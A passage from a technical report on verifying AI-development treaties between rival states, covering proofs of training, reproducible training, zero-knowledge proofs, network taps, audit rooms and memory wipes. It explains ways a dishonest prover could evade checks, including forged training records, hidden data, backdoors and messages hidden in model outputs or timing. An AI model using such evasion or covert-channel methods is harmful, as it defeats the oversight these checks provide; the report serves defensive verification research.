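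This would deter a thief who wanted a model cheaply, but a state might gladly pay twice for a training run that its rival did not know about. Later researchers also found forgeries that needed less computation. A forger could choose starting weights that were already close to the final ones and pass them off as random, or construct data that pushed the weights in a chosen direction. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, attribute the weakness to the small differences between honest runs, which force the verifier to be lenient. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) offers a guarantee against cheats motivated by money, such as cryptocurrency miners, but this is little help against a government that will accept a financial loss to gain a military advantage.

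*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a harder target, proof-of-training-data. The prover must convince the verifier which data produced a set of weights, and a dishonest prover should fail even if it uses more compute on the forgery than on the original training.

One tool stops the prover from choosing a convenient starting point for training. The prover hashes every item of training data, combines the hashes with a number it chooses, and hashes the result. This gives a seed that fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one item would change both, so the prover cannot work backwards from the weights it wants.

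The other tool relies on memorisation. A model predicts text slightly better just after training on it. Choi and colleagues measure this effect by subtracting the model's error on an item from its average error on text it has never seen. In an honest transcript, this score jumps at the checkpoint immediately after the model trains on the item. In experiments on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the test detected transcripts that joined two separate runs and others that filled a gap with invented checkpoints. Checking 1% of the data this way would take only 1.3% as much compute as the training, because the verifier runs the model without retraining it.

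Memorisation tests cannot find data that the prover never mentions. When the researchers secretly added computer code to one segment of the GPT-2 run, equal to 5% of that segment's data, the memorisation test missed it, but repeating the segment exposed it. A prover who added a modest amount of data to only a few segments could still escape detection, because the verifier might not repeat the right ones. The seed also does not work for reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily, because the model generates its own data during training, so nobody can hash it in advance. Choi and colleagues present their tests as heuristics, without a proof that they resist every attack.

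### Three hundred checks a day

Repeating a segment is still the decisive test, and the verifier can afford it only for a sample. As in the earlier example of false entries, n random checks all miss an illicit share p of the recorded work with probability (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of detection, this must equal 0.05, so

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p.

The approximation holds because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Conversely, after n checks without a mismatch, the verifier can be 95% confident that the illicit share is below 3 ÷ n.

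At the example site, 300 matching checks limit the illicit share of one day's work to about 1%, or 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The verifier makes 109,500 checks in a year. If they all match, the average illicit share for the year is below about 0.003%, which is also 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The limit is the same because it is always three times the work each check stands for, about 1.15 × 10^22 FLOP, so the prover gains nothing by spreading the cheating over the year.

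This limit is 0.35% of the treaty's threshold, so enforcing the rule takes fewer than 300 checks a day. A hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would be 1/126 of the year's work, and 378 checks over the year, about one a day, would catch it with 95% probability. The extra checks would catch a run sooner. With 300 a day, the verifier would probably catch a secret run on 1,000 chips on its first day, more than nine months before it was due to finish.

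The checks require little computation. If each one repeats an hour of one chip's work, 300 of them would keep 12.5 chips busy for a day. The length of each check affects the amount of computation but not the odds of detection, so the verifier could use shorter pieces.

These figures assume that the prover committed every workload before the verifier chose the samples, since the verifier cannot sample work that is missing from the records. They also assume that the verifier samples in proportion to compute. Suppose the prover records 10,000 jobs in a day, and one illicit job uses 10% of the site's compute. A verifier who picks 300 jobs at random has a 3% chance of including the illicit one, while a verifier who picks 300 chip-hours at random is almost certain to include at least one from that job.

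### Two honest runs that disagree

A check gives a clear answer only if an honest repetition reproduces the recorded weights exactly, because hashes cannot show a near miss.

Repeating a training run exactly is difficult because computers round after nearly every operation, which makes the order of addition matter. On a computer that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of chip split them differently. Even on one chip, memory delays can change which thread finishes first, and therefore the order of addition. Dividing an AI model among more chips also changes the order.

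*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes other causes. When multiplying two numbers and adding a third, some programs round once and others twice. Apple's chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. The same seed gives different random numbers on different chips.

Low-precision number formats make the problem worse. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) split an eight-billion-parameter model across four chips instead of two. This changed 18 times as many of the model's predictions in a 4-bit format as in a 16-bit one.

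If a verifier accepts no differences between a training run and its recomputation, honest runs will cause false alarms, but allowing small differences lets a cheat hide small changes. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few data points are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret signal can trigger.

### Making the bits match

Srivastava and colleagues had the trainer calculate in a more precise format and then round the results. Two chips usually round to the same value. When a result lies close to the midpoint between two values, the trainer records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. This reproduced training exactly on three types of Nvidia chip, for models with 23 million and 117 million parameters. The records are large, at 18 megabytes for each training step of a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters.

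*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) instead fixes the order of operations. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum of many smaller products. The software lets a chip calculate different entries at the same time but always adds the terms within an entry in the same order. In 2025 it worked only on one chip at a time and only in a 32-bit format, which is much slower than the formats in commercial use.

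Verde also includes a procedure for settling disputes when two parties run the same training program and get different results. Each party sends a referee the hashes of its checkpoints, and the referee finds the first pair that differ. The parties then rerun the stretch of training just before that checkpoint, saving checkpoints more often, until they have narrowed the dispute to a single training step. They compare hashes for every operation in that step, and the referee recalculates only the first operation on which they disagree. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

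The procedure gives the right result as long as at least one party is honest. This suits a treaty between two rivals, since each state knows whether it has followed the program. It would also ease the attribution problem by narrowing a hash mismatch for a whole run to one disputed multiplication, which each state could do on its own computers. The states would still not know whether the wrong answer came from a faulty chip or from cheating, and the numbers in the multiplication might include some of the prover's weights.

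Donaghy and colleagues extended the fixed-order method to a cluster and used it to train Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion parameters. Anyone can repeat any step of the run on a single machine, such as an Apple computer or one with an ordinary processor, and get the same bits. The order of the training data does not depend on the number of chips, and the software calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence.

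Rhyner and colleagues found a way to make the order of addition irrelevant. A 4-bit number has so few digits that a sum of products often fits within the chip's 24 binary digits, in which case the chip never rounds. In their tests, 99.2% of matrix multiplication results met this condition. The software quickly identifies results that are certain to be exact and uses slower exact arithmetic for the rest. After 200 training steps, a model with eight billion parameters was identical on AMD and Nvidia chips.

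| Method | Where repeated runs match | Added training time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core | The same set-up | 2% | Verifier needs an identical cluster |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Three types of Nvidia chip | 20–40% | Bulky rounding records |
| Arun and colleagues | Different Nvidia chips | 67% on an A100, 374% on the older T4 | One chip at a time |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Ordinary processors, Nvidia and Apple chips | 420–580% | Very slow |
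| Rhyner and colleagues | AMD and Nvidia chips, in several layouts | 12–61% | 4-bit training only |

Most of this slowdown falls on the prover, which has to use the reproducible method for the entire run so that the verifier has exact results to compare with. At Open-1B's speed, the example site's 100,000 chips would do the work of fewer than 20,000. With the method of Rhyner and colleagues, they would do the work of 62,000 to 89,000. A state might accept the smaller loss in return for a treaty it wanted.

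Repeating a run takes less computation if the verifier uses the same set-up as the prover. According to *DASH* (2026), many companies already make their training repeatable for their own reasons, although this can reduce speed by up to 37.9%. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek made the training software for its V4 model repeatable from end to end. But a verifier who must use the prover's type of chip may have to trust a chip that the other side designed. The exact method is more promising for rivals because an exact sum has only one correct answer, so each state could use its own hardware. The published test covered two American makes of chip, and a Chinese chip would have to meet the same conditions.

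Data centres also spend much of their time answering users, which is easier to repeat than training. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that unmodified programs on Nvidia chips gave identical results unless they used certain functions that add numbers in no fixed order. Such functions have become rare. Where software has to enforce repeatable answers, the overhead has been falling. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts it at 61.5% for one early method and about 34% for an improved version, and describes exact repetition of large models as a "tractable engineering problem". The evidence supports that view, at least for models of up to about 14 billion parameters.

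Repeating a training run requires the prover to put its data and weights somewhere the verifier can check them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls a computing facility that both sides trust "a tall order".

### A training step as equations

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the need for such a facility. The prover turns the calculation into equations and shows that it knows numbers that satisfy them all, without revealing those numbers.

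A model with one weight is enough to show how. The model multiplies an input x by its weight w and compares the result with the correct answer y. Training reduces the square of the error e. With a learning rate of 1/8, one step consists of three equations:

e = wx − y

g = 2ex

8w′ = 8w − g

The gradient g is the rate at which the squared error changes with the weight, and w′ is the new weight. If w = 3, x = 2 and y = 10, then e = −4, g = −16 and w′ = 5. The new model gives the right answer, because 5 × 2 = 10. The prover commits to all these numbers and proves that they satisfy the equations without revealing any of them. The next step must start from the committed w′, which links the steps into one run.

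Real models need some additional techniques, which *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes for language models. The proof system works with whole numbers, so the prover has to scale and round every fraction. With a scale of 100, the product 1.25 × 0.50 becomes 125 × 50 = 6,250. Dividing by 100 to restore the scale gives 62 with a remainder of 50, and the prover also has to show that the remainder is between 0 and 99. Simple equations cannot express functions such as exponentials, so the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table.

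A method called sumcheck lets a verifier check a matrix multiplication without repeating it. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion products, far too many to verify one at a time. The prover treats each matrix as a polynomial that takes the matrix's values at certain points. The verifier picks a random point, which reduces the claim to one sum of 4,096 products. In each of 12 rounds, the verifier sends another random number and the sum halves in length. At the end, the verifier checks only one value of each matrix's polynomial against the prover's commitments. If the prover had changed even one entry of the result, the result's polynomial would differ from the correct one at almost every point, so the random choice would almost certainly expose the change.

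This makes the verifier's work small, but the prover still has to process every number in every matrix. Training multiplies the prover's work because every step requires a proof of the model's predictions, the gradients and the update to the weights. Common training methods also calculate a square root and a division for every weight. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, calls training "substantially harder" to prove than inference.

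### Decades of proving for three days of training

Garg and colleagues introduced zero-knowledge proofs of training in 2023 for simple statistical models. In 2024, a system called Kaizen extended them to VGG-11, an image-recognition network. Kaizen folds the proof for each step into the next, so the final proof does not grow with the length of the run. Each step takes about 15 minutes to prove. At that rate, proving a run of 18,000 steps, the length of the GPT-2 experiment by Choi and colleagues, would take 188 days, even for this small network.

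Proofs of inference have advanced faster. In 2024, zkLLM proved one pass through a language model with 125 million parameters in just over a minute. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) presents a compiler that produces proofs for many kinds of model, up to six times faster than an earlier general-purpose system.

Liang and colleagues handle much larger models, but despite its title, their paper does not prove training. The prover commits to a finished model, the auditor chooses some text, and the prover shows how well the model predicts it. The proof therefore takes the same amount of work however long the training took. The reported times come from measurements of the main operations in a language model.

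| System | What it proves | Model | Proving time | Size or checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | Training, step by step | VGG-11, about 10 million parameters | 15 minutes a step | Under 2 MB |
| zkLLM (2024) | One pass through a model | 125 million parameters | Over a minute | Under 200 kB |
| Liang and colleagues | A finished model's score on chosen text | 1.1–1.5 billion parameters | 41–59 seconds | Checked in under half a second |
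| Liang and colleagues | The same | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds | Checked in under half a second |

The score could still be useful for a treaty that limited what models can do. But Liang and colleagues designed the system to stop developers from exaggerating a model's abilities, while a state under such a treaty would want to understate them. The state could commit to a weaker model and prove that model's low score.

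These figures allow a rough estimate of how far proofs are from being practical for frontier training. A pass through 13 billion parameters for a text of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 1.3 × 10^13 FLOP. If the 131 seconds are for a text of that length, the prover handles about 10^11 FLOP a second, 1/4,000 of the speed of a chip at the example site. At that rate, 100,000 provers would take about 31 years to prove a run of 10^25 FLOP, compared with 2.9 days for the training. This assumes that gradients take no more computing to prove than predictions and that joining the pieces takes none. Arun and colleagues estimate that a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the work it proves, which would raise the 31 years to at least 79. For proofs to add only 10% to the computing needed for training, they would have to become at least 40,000 times more efficient.

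Proving only a sample of the work would be more realistic. One random check a day was enough to catch a run of 10^25 FLOP at the example site. At the same speed, proving one chip-hour of work a day would occupy about 160 provers, and shorter pieces would need fewer. The verifier could check work at random without seeing the prover's data. However, someone would first have to achieve that speed for gradients, and the proof would have to match the chip's own rounding. Liang and colleagues avoid the rounding problem by using a rounded copy of the weights, but this would not reproduce the original training.

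### What an accurate record leaves open

Even a perfect proof would cover only the declared runs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate checking declared work from showing that no undeclared work took place in known or hidden data centres.

In a known data centre, the verifier can compare the declared work with what the chips could have done, but this requires accurate times as well as accurate results. A prover could declare a genuine job that its chips can finish in 90 minutes and claim that it took 100. Repeating the job would reproduce the declared results, but the prover would have ten spare minutes for secret work. At the example site, that tenth of capacity would be enough to reach the threshold in 29 days. Baker and colleagues say that estimating how efficiently a given job should run still needs research. To rule out a hidden run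 at the example site, the verifier would have to estimate this efficiency to within 1%, for software that the prover wrote and knows better.

The prover could also declare the right calculation but mislead the verifier about its purpose. Repeating a step confirms that certain data and code produced certain weights, but not that a file labelled as medical text contains only medical text, or that code described as a weather simulation isn't actually training a model. Baker and colleagues also treat detecting data and code written to deceive a verifier who repeats the run as an unsolved problem. For a rule based only on total FLOP, the verifier could count every operation at the site as training, but that would include climate models and answers to users, and the prover would exceed the threshold in three days of ordinary business.

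## An audit room built without mutually trusted chips

To repeat part of the prover's work, the verifier needs a computer that can read the prover's data and weights. The prover must be sure that this computer will not leak them, and the verifier must be sure that it will report a mismatch. With FlexHEG or a commercial enclave, a single chip is supposed to meet both requirements. Cankaya's 2026 working draft does without a mutually trusted chip. Arms control engineers never managed to produce a mutually trusted device for warheads either. Each state would bring its own computers, and simple optical parts that either side can examine would control what passes between the computers.

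### A tap in one building and a test in another

The design builds on a two-part scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Networking equipment in the prover's data centre would copy the traffic between groups of chips into the prover's archive and send the verifier a stream of hashes. Both states would build and guard a second data centre on neutral territory to run the tests. The prover would send encrypted records to this site, where computers would compare them with the hashes and an agreed program would look for violations. The verifier could add secret test questions. The site would release only the verdict and then delete the prover's data.

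Add-on equipment has practical advantages over new features in AI chips. Nobody can fully inspect a finished AI chip without destroying it, and redesigned chips would take years to reach data centres. A device that only copies and hashes traffic can use older manufacturing methods, so the two states could make it together. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests that such devices might need only several months of focused work.

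The scheme could also give the verifier some leverage. Equipment at the edge of the data centre would encrypt a newly trained model with one key from each state, and the verifier would hand over its key only after the model had passed the tests. A prover that had spent months on the model would want to settle any dispute quickly. But a verifier could also delay a rival's best model by inventing doubts about it and withholding its key.

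Armed forces would be reluctant to reveal where their computers are, so the Oxford scheme has a more speculative variant for them. Both states inspect a small data centre inside a shipping container and seal it. The owner then moves the container to a secret place, and it continues to send hashes from there. The verifier might still find it by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a minor earthquake and noting exactly when the container's sensors reacted.

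The main scheme still has two problems. The neutral site would hold secrets that both states most want to protect, and both would have to trust the networking equipment. The Oxford paper raises the question of whether independently designed devices, none of them trusted by both sides, could produce the same hashes side by side. Cankaya's architecture is a detailed attempt to do this. It also puts the audit room inside the prover's site, so confidential data never leaves, even encrypted.

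### One question and its answer

Suppose a treaty lets each state run only approved models and bans certain uses of them, such as designing biological weapons. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect is secretly using an approved model for a banned purpose, and expects a system that can detect this to catch secret training too.

The question enters a group of servers through a cable fitted with a network tap, a device that copies passing traffic. The tap receives the question, the answer, engineers' commands and file transfers as one continuous stream. It cuts the stream into pieces and hashes each piece without interpreting its contents. Its circuits have no other function and nobody can reprogram them, which leaves an attacker little to exploit. Simplified accounts of the design, nicknamed "Glass Perimeter", describe a separate hash for each answer, which would be more convenient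 but would require a more complicated tap.

Only the hashes leave the building. They carry no timestamps, because a compromised device could hide a message in the last digits. Instead, each state records when the hashes arrive. The prover calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.

The prover stores the traffic and writes a manifest, which might list hashes 5,001 to 5,040 as the answer to request 812. The manifest helps the verifier choose which traffic to inspect. Without it, the verifier would have to ask for long stretches of traffic to be sure of getting a complete answer. The verifier does not have to trust the manifest, since the audit will test it.

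Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends the list to the audit room. The prover must supply the matching traffic, the model's weights and the details needed to repeat the computation exactly, such as the software version and the number of requests the chips processed together. Splitters send identical copies to at least three small groups of computers, including one the prover trusts, one the verifier trusts and one from a third party.

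Each group reassembles the question and answer, compares them with the hashes and reruns the model on the question. If the new answer matches the recorded one, the group checks whether the model was on the approved list and whether the answer served a banned purpose. Judging purpose may require an AI program.

The groups compare their verdicts, and a message leaves the room only if they agree. If the check passes, the message might contain only the hashes the verifier chose. If the check finds a violation, the message could also identify the hashes of the suspicious data without revealing the data. As with repeated training, a few hundred random checks a day are enough to limit cheating at a very large site.

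Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the room. Cankaya starts from a measurement in which proving one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model took 803 seconds. At that speed, 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 answers a day. If all the proofs succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the answers broke the rules. The proofs would still have to match the chips' rounding.

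### Glass, lasers and two sets of electronics

An optical splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, so that light entering one continues along both. It has no electronics that could hide a program, and an inspector can examine the join under a microscope. If one side wants a closer look, it can demand a part without warning and send it to a laboratory while a spare takes its place.

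One-way links are almost as simple. The sending end has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end has a sensor but no laser. An optical isolator between them blocks light travelling backwards, and the prover can also add splitters to check for light travelling the wrong way. The verifier would use such a link to send its list of hashes into the audit room.

Checking the verifier's tap takes more steps. A splitter gives the prover a copy of each hash, but the tap's laser could hide a message in tiny changes of timing or wavelength that a comparison of hashes would miss. The prover therefore removes these changes by passing the signal through its own relay, which converts the light to electricity and sends out fresh light on its own schedule. Because the prover could use the relay to alter the hashes, another splitter returns a copy of the relayed light to the verifier's tap, which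 compares it with what it sent. Both states have to trust the glass splitters, but neither has to trust the other's electronics.

In the audit room, each state also has to worry about the security of its own computers. A simple machine that compares strings of bits is fairly easy to secure, but a processor fast enough to run a large model is not, and the verifier may have to use a foreign one. Cankaya divides the work between them. The simple machine sends the fast processor the model and the question but not the recorded answer, then compares the processor's output with that answer. Without the recorded answer to copy, a compromised processor would have to do the calculation.

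The prover could get around this protection because it supplies the question, and could hide the expected answer in it for a chip with the right back door to find. To pass a false record this way, the prover would need a working back door in every group of computers except its own. This is a good reason to buy the verifier's and the third party's chips from different manufacturers.

All these precautions depend on the tapped cables being the only way for information to leave the building. Guards or cameras would have to watch who touches the equipment, and the verifier would install radio and sound sensors that could send nothing except an alarm. Governments already build rooms that keep signals in, but their filters are mostly assembled by hand and too slow to produce for whole data centres. Cankaya suggests radio jamming and cheaper filters on the power lines to limit hidden communication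 to less than a few thousand bits a second.

At 1,000 bits a second, sending a model with a trillion one-byte weights out of the building would take about 250 years. The same channel could carry 10.8 megabytes a day, roughly the text of 20 novels. The limit would therefore stop a prover from smuggling out a secret model, but the prover could still run the model inside and smuggle out its outputs.

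The audit room needs stricter protection because the verifier's computers there work directly on the prover's secrets, and even a few leaked bits could matter. The room might be as small as three server racks, which would make heavy shielding and constant guarding more affordable.

### The information in a failed check

Comparing every output before it leaves does not stop all leaks. Suppose the verifier's computer in the audit room is programmed to reveal whether a certain model has more than a trillion weights. If the model is that large, the computer returns a wrong verdict, the other computers' verdicts don't match it, and no message leaves. The verifier then learns that the model has more than a trillion weights if no verdict arrives, and that it doesn't if one arrives as usual.

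Cankaya counts this as a leak of one bit per deliberate fault, and proposes an agreed limit on the number of faults, beyond which the states would investigate. The limit has to be low, because the verifier can also learn something from which checks fail. The example site could expect about 110 innocent faults in its 109,500 checks a year. A dishonest computer that could choose which 110 checks failed would have C(109,500, 110) possible patterns to choose from. The information in that choice is

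log₂ C(109,500, 110) ≈ 1,250 bits,

enough for almost five 256-bit encryption keys. A limit of ten faults a year would reduce it to about 146 bits, but honest equipment would then have to fail less than once in 10,000 checks.

Releasing one combined verdict a day, at a fixed hour, would be a simpler protection. The verifier would then learn from a missing verdict only that something had failed that day, which limits the leak to about 365 bits a year however often the equipment fails. The verifier would wait until the end of the day for the result, but a secret training run takes much longer than a day.

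### Sending secrets through the front door

A malicious prover could also try to send the results of secret work through the tapped cable, disguised as ordinary traffic. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway to prevent this. It hashes all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre and removes many of the places where a message could be hidden.

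Network software fills parts of each data packet with arbitrary numbers, such as the starting point for counting the bytes in a connection. A prover could hide a secret there. The gateway overwrites these fields with new random numbers, but whoever chose those numbers could also use them to send messages, so the two states choose them together. Each side's device picks a string of bits and commits to it with a hash, and then both reveal their strings. The gateway combines the strings, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. If the prover picked 0110 and the verifier 1011, the result is 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because each must commit before seeing the other's string.

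A prover could also hide a signal in the timing of packets. A fast cable can carry up to about 625,000 small packets in ten milliseconds, so a prover who varied the number sent in each ten-millisecond window could send about 19 bits per window, or 1,900 bits a second. The order of packets from different connections could carry far more. The gateway would hold packets briefly and release a fixed number per connection in a fixed order, leaving only the opening and closing of connections as a signal.

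The largest leak is in the AI's answers. An AI system often has several suitable next words, and a prover could choose among them to encode a secret message. Repeating the computation exposes most such choices, but a check that tolerates small rounding differences still lets through about 0.1 bits per token. If each chip at the example site produced 2,000 tokens a second, the whole site could leak 20 million bits a second, enough to leak a trillion one-byte weights in less than five days. This worst case assumes that every chip is answering users and that the prover controls every answer, but even a hundredth of that rate would leak the model in about 15 months. The design therefore depends on bit-for-bit repetition, which would prevent this leak.

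The prover could also fake hardware failures and send information through the point at which each answer breaks off. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each failure could carry 13 bits. A site with 100,000 chips might have 48 unexpected failures a day, which could carry about 600 bits in total. That is far too little to steal a model, but ample for a short instruction or the result of a secret simulation.

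The gateway limits only what leaves. Users can write whatever they like, so the prover could hide instructions for a secret job in ordinary questions. The paper leaves this problem to future work.

Network taps are well established. Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to copy and timestamp the traffic of its Frankfurt exchange, and telephone companies use taps for lawful interception. But those taps do not have to withstand a hostile state that owns the building, and there is still little evidence for the treaty version. Cankaya and colleagues tested a software simulation that handled 39 million bits a second, and they say the full design still needs empirical validation. If every token at the example site left in its own 200-byte packet, the gateways would have to handle 320 billion bits a second, about 8,000 times the simulation's speed. Existing commercial equipment can process traffic at such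 rates. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot under construction that will combine network taps with recomputation on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips.

### Secret work that stays on the servers

A tap at the edge of the building cannot detect a model that the prover trains and keeps inside. Cankaya therefore suggests using the contents of the computers' memory as an optional second source of evidence.

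In a memory challenge, a device under the verifier's control asks a server for a random piece of the data the prover claims to be holding, and times the reply. A server can read its own working memory in about 100 billionths of a second, while fetching the data from another server takes ten to twenty times as long. A late reply suggests the server was holding something else. Cankaya knows of no one who has used this method over a network to tell the memory of two neighbouring servers apart. The device would have to be close to the servers, because network delays could hide the difference.

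A memory wipe uses the same kind of challenge to show that the server's memory holds nothing else. The verifier fills the entire memory with random data, which the prover cannot compress to make room, and then asks for random samples. Suppose a chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and the prover keeps one gigabyte for part of a secret model. One eightieth of the random data is then missing, and the chance that n samples all miss the gap is (79/80)^n. About 240 samples would expose the gap with 95% probability. The prover could cheat by fetching the missing data from elsewhere, so the verifier would have to disconnect the server or detect the resulting delay.

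Wiping would hinder a prover who wanted to train a secret model on 1,000 chips for 289 days. At every wipe, the prover would have to send the unfinished weights out through a tap and bring them back later as traffic it could not explain. Clearing the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and clearing their storage drives would take hours. A half-hour memory wipe each week would take up only 0.3% of the site's computing time, but wiping the drives would take up several times as much, and a prover would prefer to hide its weights on whatever the verifier wiped least often. Storage drives also contain spare capacity that ordinary commands cannot reach, and how much a prover could hide there is an open question.

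Amodo Design, the engineering firm building the pilot, lists memory wiping among its current projects and has run a first test, which Cankaya describes as early-stage work. It is not yet known whether wiping would work against a state that had modified its own servers.

### A training run is harder to cut into pieces

Cankaya's design suits running chatbots better than training models. A group of a few hundred chips can run a chatbot on its own, so a tap around each group records a clear input and output. Auditors can then reproduce one answer without involving the rest of the site.

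In ordinary training, thousands of chips work on the same model and exchange results after every step. A tap around a small group would have to record these exchanges, which travel on the fastest cables in the building. The full record would be too large for anyone to store. With the direct links of an H100, the example site's 100,000 chips could exchange about two million times as many bytes as the site would send its users, even if it sent every token in a separate packet.

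Cankaya suggests two ways around this. The verifier could put the tap around the whole training cluster, or use optical equipment to record the internal traffic only at random moments. The second approach requires splitting extremely fast light signals without making them too weak to read, a problem Amodo is investigating.

If the tap surrounds the whole cluster, the audit has to repeat the cluster's work from one saved checkpoint to the next. If a run uses 10,000 chips and saves its weights every hour, repeating one interval takes 10,000 chip-hours. An audit room with 12.5 chips, enough for 300 single-chip checks a day, would need 33 days to do this. The audit can't check one chip's share alone, because that chip's results depend on data from the other chips, which the outer tap never recorded.

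The prover could save its weights more often. With a checkpoint every ten seconds, repeating one interval would take about 28 chip-hours, or a little over two hours in the audit room. But saving a trillion one-byte weights that often would fill 8.6 petabytes a day, not counting the other numbers the software needs to resume training.

Loosely coupled training might fit the design better. Methods such as DiLoCo divide a cluster into "islands", which train separately on their own data and occasionally combine their results. If the example run used 100 islands of 100 chips and combined their results every hour, an audit could repeat one island's hour in 100 chip-hours. The audit room could do three such checks a day, or about 1,100 a year, and 378 a year would be enough to expose a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP. A tap around each island would also record a manageable amount of traffic.

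This idea is promising, but nobody has shown that it works in an audit. Each island's work would have to be exactly repeatable. Some newer versions of the method skip slow machines, so the prover would also have to record which results each round included. Another drawback is that a developer who can train across islands in one building can more easily spread a run across small, undeclared sites.

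### Cheating, a bug or a flipped bit

An audit can end without a clean verdict in three ways, and Cankaya treats them differently.

| What happens | Possible causes | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The prover cannot supply data that matches a hash | Lost, altered or withheld records | The prover fails the check |
| The repeated work gives a different result | False details, a technical fault or work other than the prover claimed | Investigation |
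| The audit computers disagree | A fault in one of them, or an attack | No message leaves, and an investigation begins |

The first rule is strict, but it gives the prover a good reason to keep spare copies. Without it, the prover could excuse any violation by claiming that a disk had failed. The other two outcomes raise the attribution problem. Cankaya compares the danger of acting too quickly with the overconfident American claims about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction.

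Repeating the check can rule out some causes. If a bit flipped in the audit room, a second check should match the record. If it flipped during the original work, the results will never match, but the states can use Verde's method to find the first operation that differs. A single wrong digit there looks more like a fault than a false record. The third party's computer can help when the two rivals' machines disagree, but it cannot show why a record is wrong if none of the three machines can reproduce it.

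The rate of mismatches over time is also evidence. At the example site, innocent faults should produce about two mismatches a week. If the prover hid work behind 1% of its records, there would be about 23. A verifier might reasonably ignore a few mismatches and still notice the difference within days.

A prover could make its equipment unreliable during the trial period so that it can hide falsified records later. If both states came to accept a failure rate of 1%, the prover could repair the faults and falsify 0.9% of its records without raising the apparent failure rate. At the example site, that much hidden work would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 321 days. The states should therefore agree on a maximum failure rate before the trials and require the prover to fix any equipment that exceeds it.

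Someone still has to decide what happens when the machines can do no more. The treaty might provide for human experts to step in, but they would need access to the secrets that the audit room exists to protect. Cankaya regards this as partly a political question.

### The price and the missing parts

Cankaya thinks governments and companies are likely to accept the system only if it costs less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. At the example site, 1% would be the price of 1,000 AI chips and their servers. He also wants installation to take weeks or months and use existing technology.

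The taps may well meet the cost target. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and consider the cost of storing the traffic negligible. Neither paper adds up the cost of filtering the power lines, shielding the halls, equipping the audit rooms and guarding everything, so the 1% is still a goal. The schedule is less convincing, because nobody has yet built the gateway from circuits that cannot be reprogrammed, and existing shielding is unsuitable for mass production.

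Cankaya published the draft to invite corrections, and includes many questions that he cannot answer:

- How much secret computing would be enough to defeat the treaty?
- Does a treaty need evidence about every piece of work, or would something simpler do?
- Can the prover account for all the traffic leaving its servers, including engineers' sessions and routine system messages?
- What would make even a state's own simple computer safe against the other side's best attackers?
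- Where should the verifier's end of the link be, and how can it stop the prover from discarding hashes on the way?
- How can both sides install the equipment and supply it with power without creating new leaks?
- How much leakage from faults and repeated checks is acceptable?
- Should every data centre have its own audit room, or should several share one?

The answer to the first question affects most of the others. If only the leak of a complete frontier model would upset the balance between the two states, a channel of 1,000 bits a second is harmless and the cheaper shielding may be enough. If a secret model could change that balance by sending its owners a few pages of advice, the prover's whole data centre would need protection nearly as strict as the audit room's, and keeping the cost to 1% would be very hard.

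## AI programs as inspectors that are erased after the verdict

The computers in Cankaya's audit room can repeat a calculation exactly, but repeating it does not show what it was for. A treaty might ban training data that explain how to make a nerve agent, or ban using an approved model to plan cyberattacks. Finding a breach of such a rule requires reading and understanding the material, and the prover would not let a rival's officials do that.

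One proposal is to have a language model, an AI program that reads and writes text, inspect the secret material. The two states would agree on a model and a question, then load the model into a sealed environment. The prover would supply the material, the model would give one of a few permitted answers, and the environment would erase everything except the answer.

Zero-knowledge proofs are a poor substitute here, even apart from the computation they require. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) points out that some checks depend on an outside judgement, such as a doctor's opinion, and that earlier research found limits on how far a short proof can replace such judgements.

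### From a trusted model to a treaty inspector

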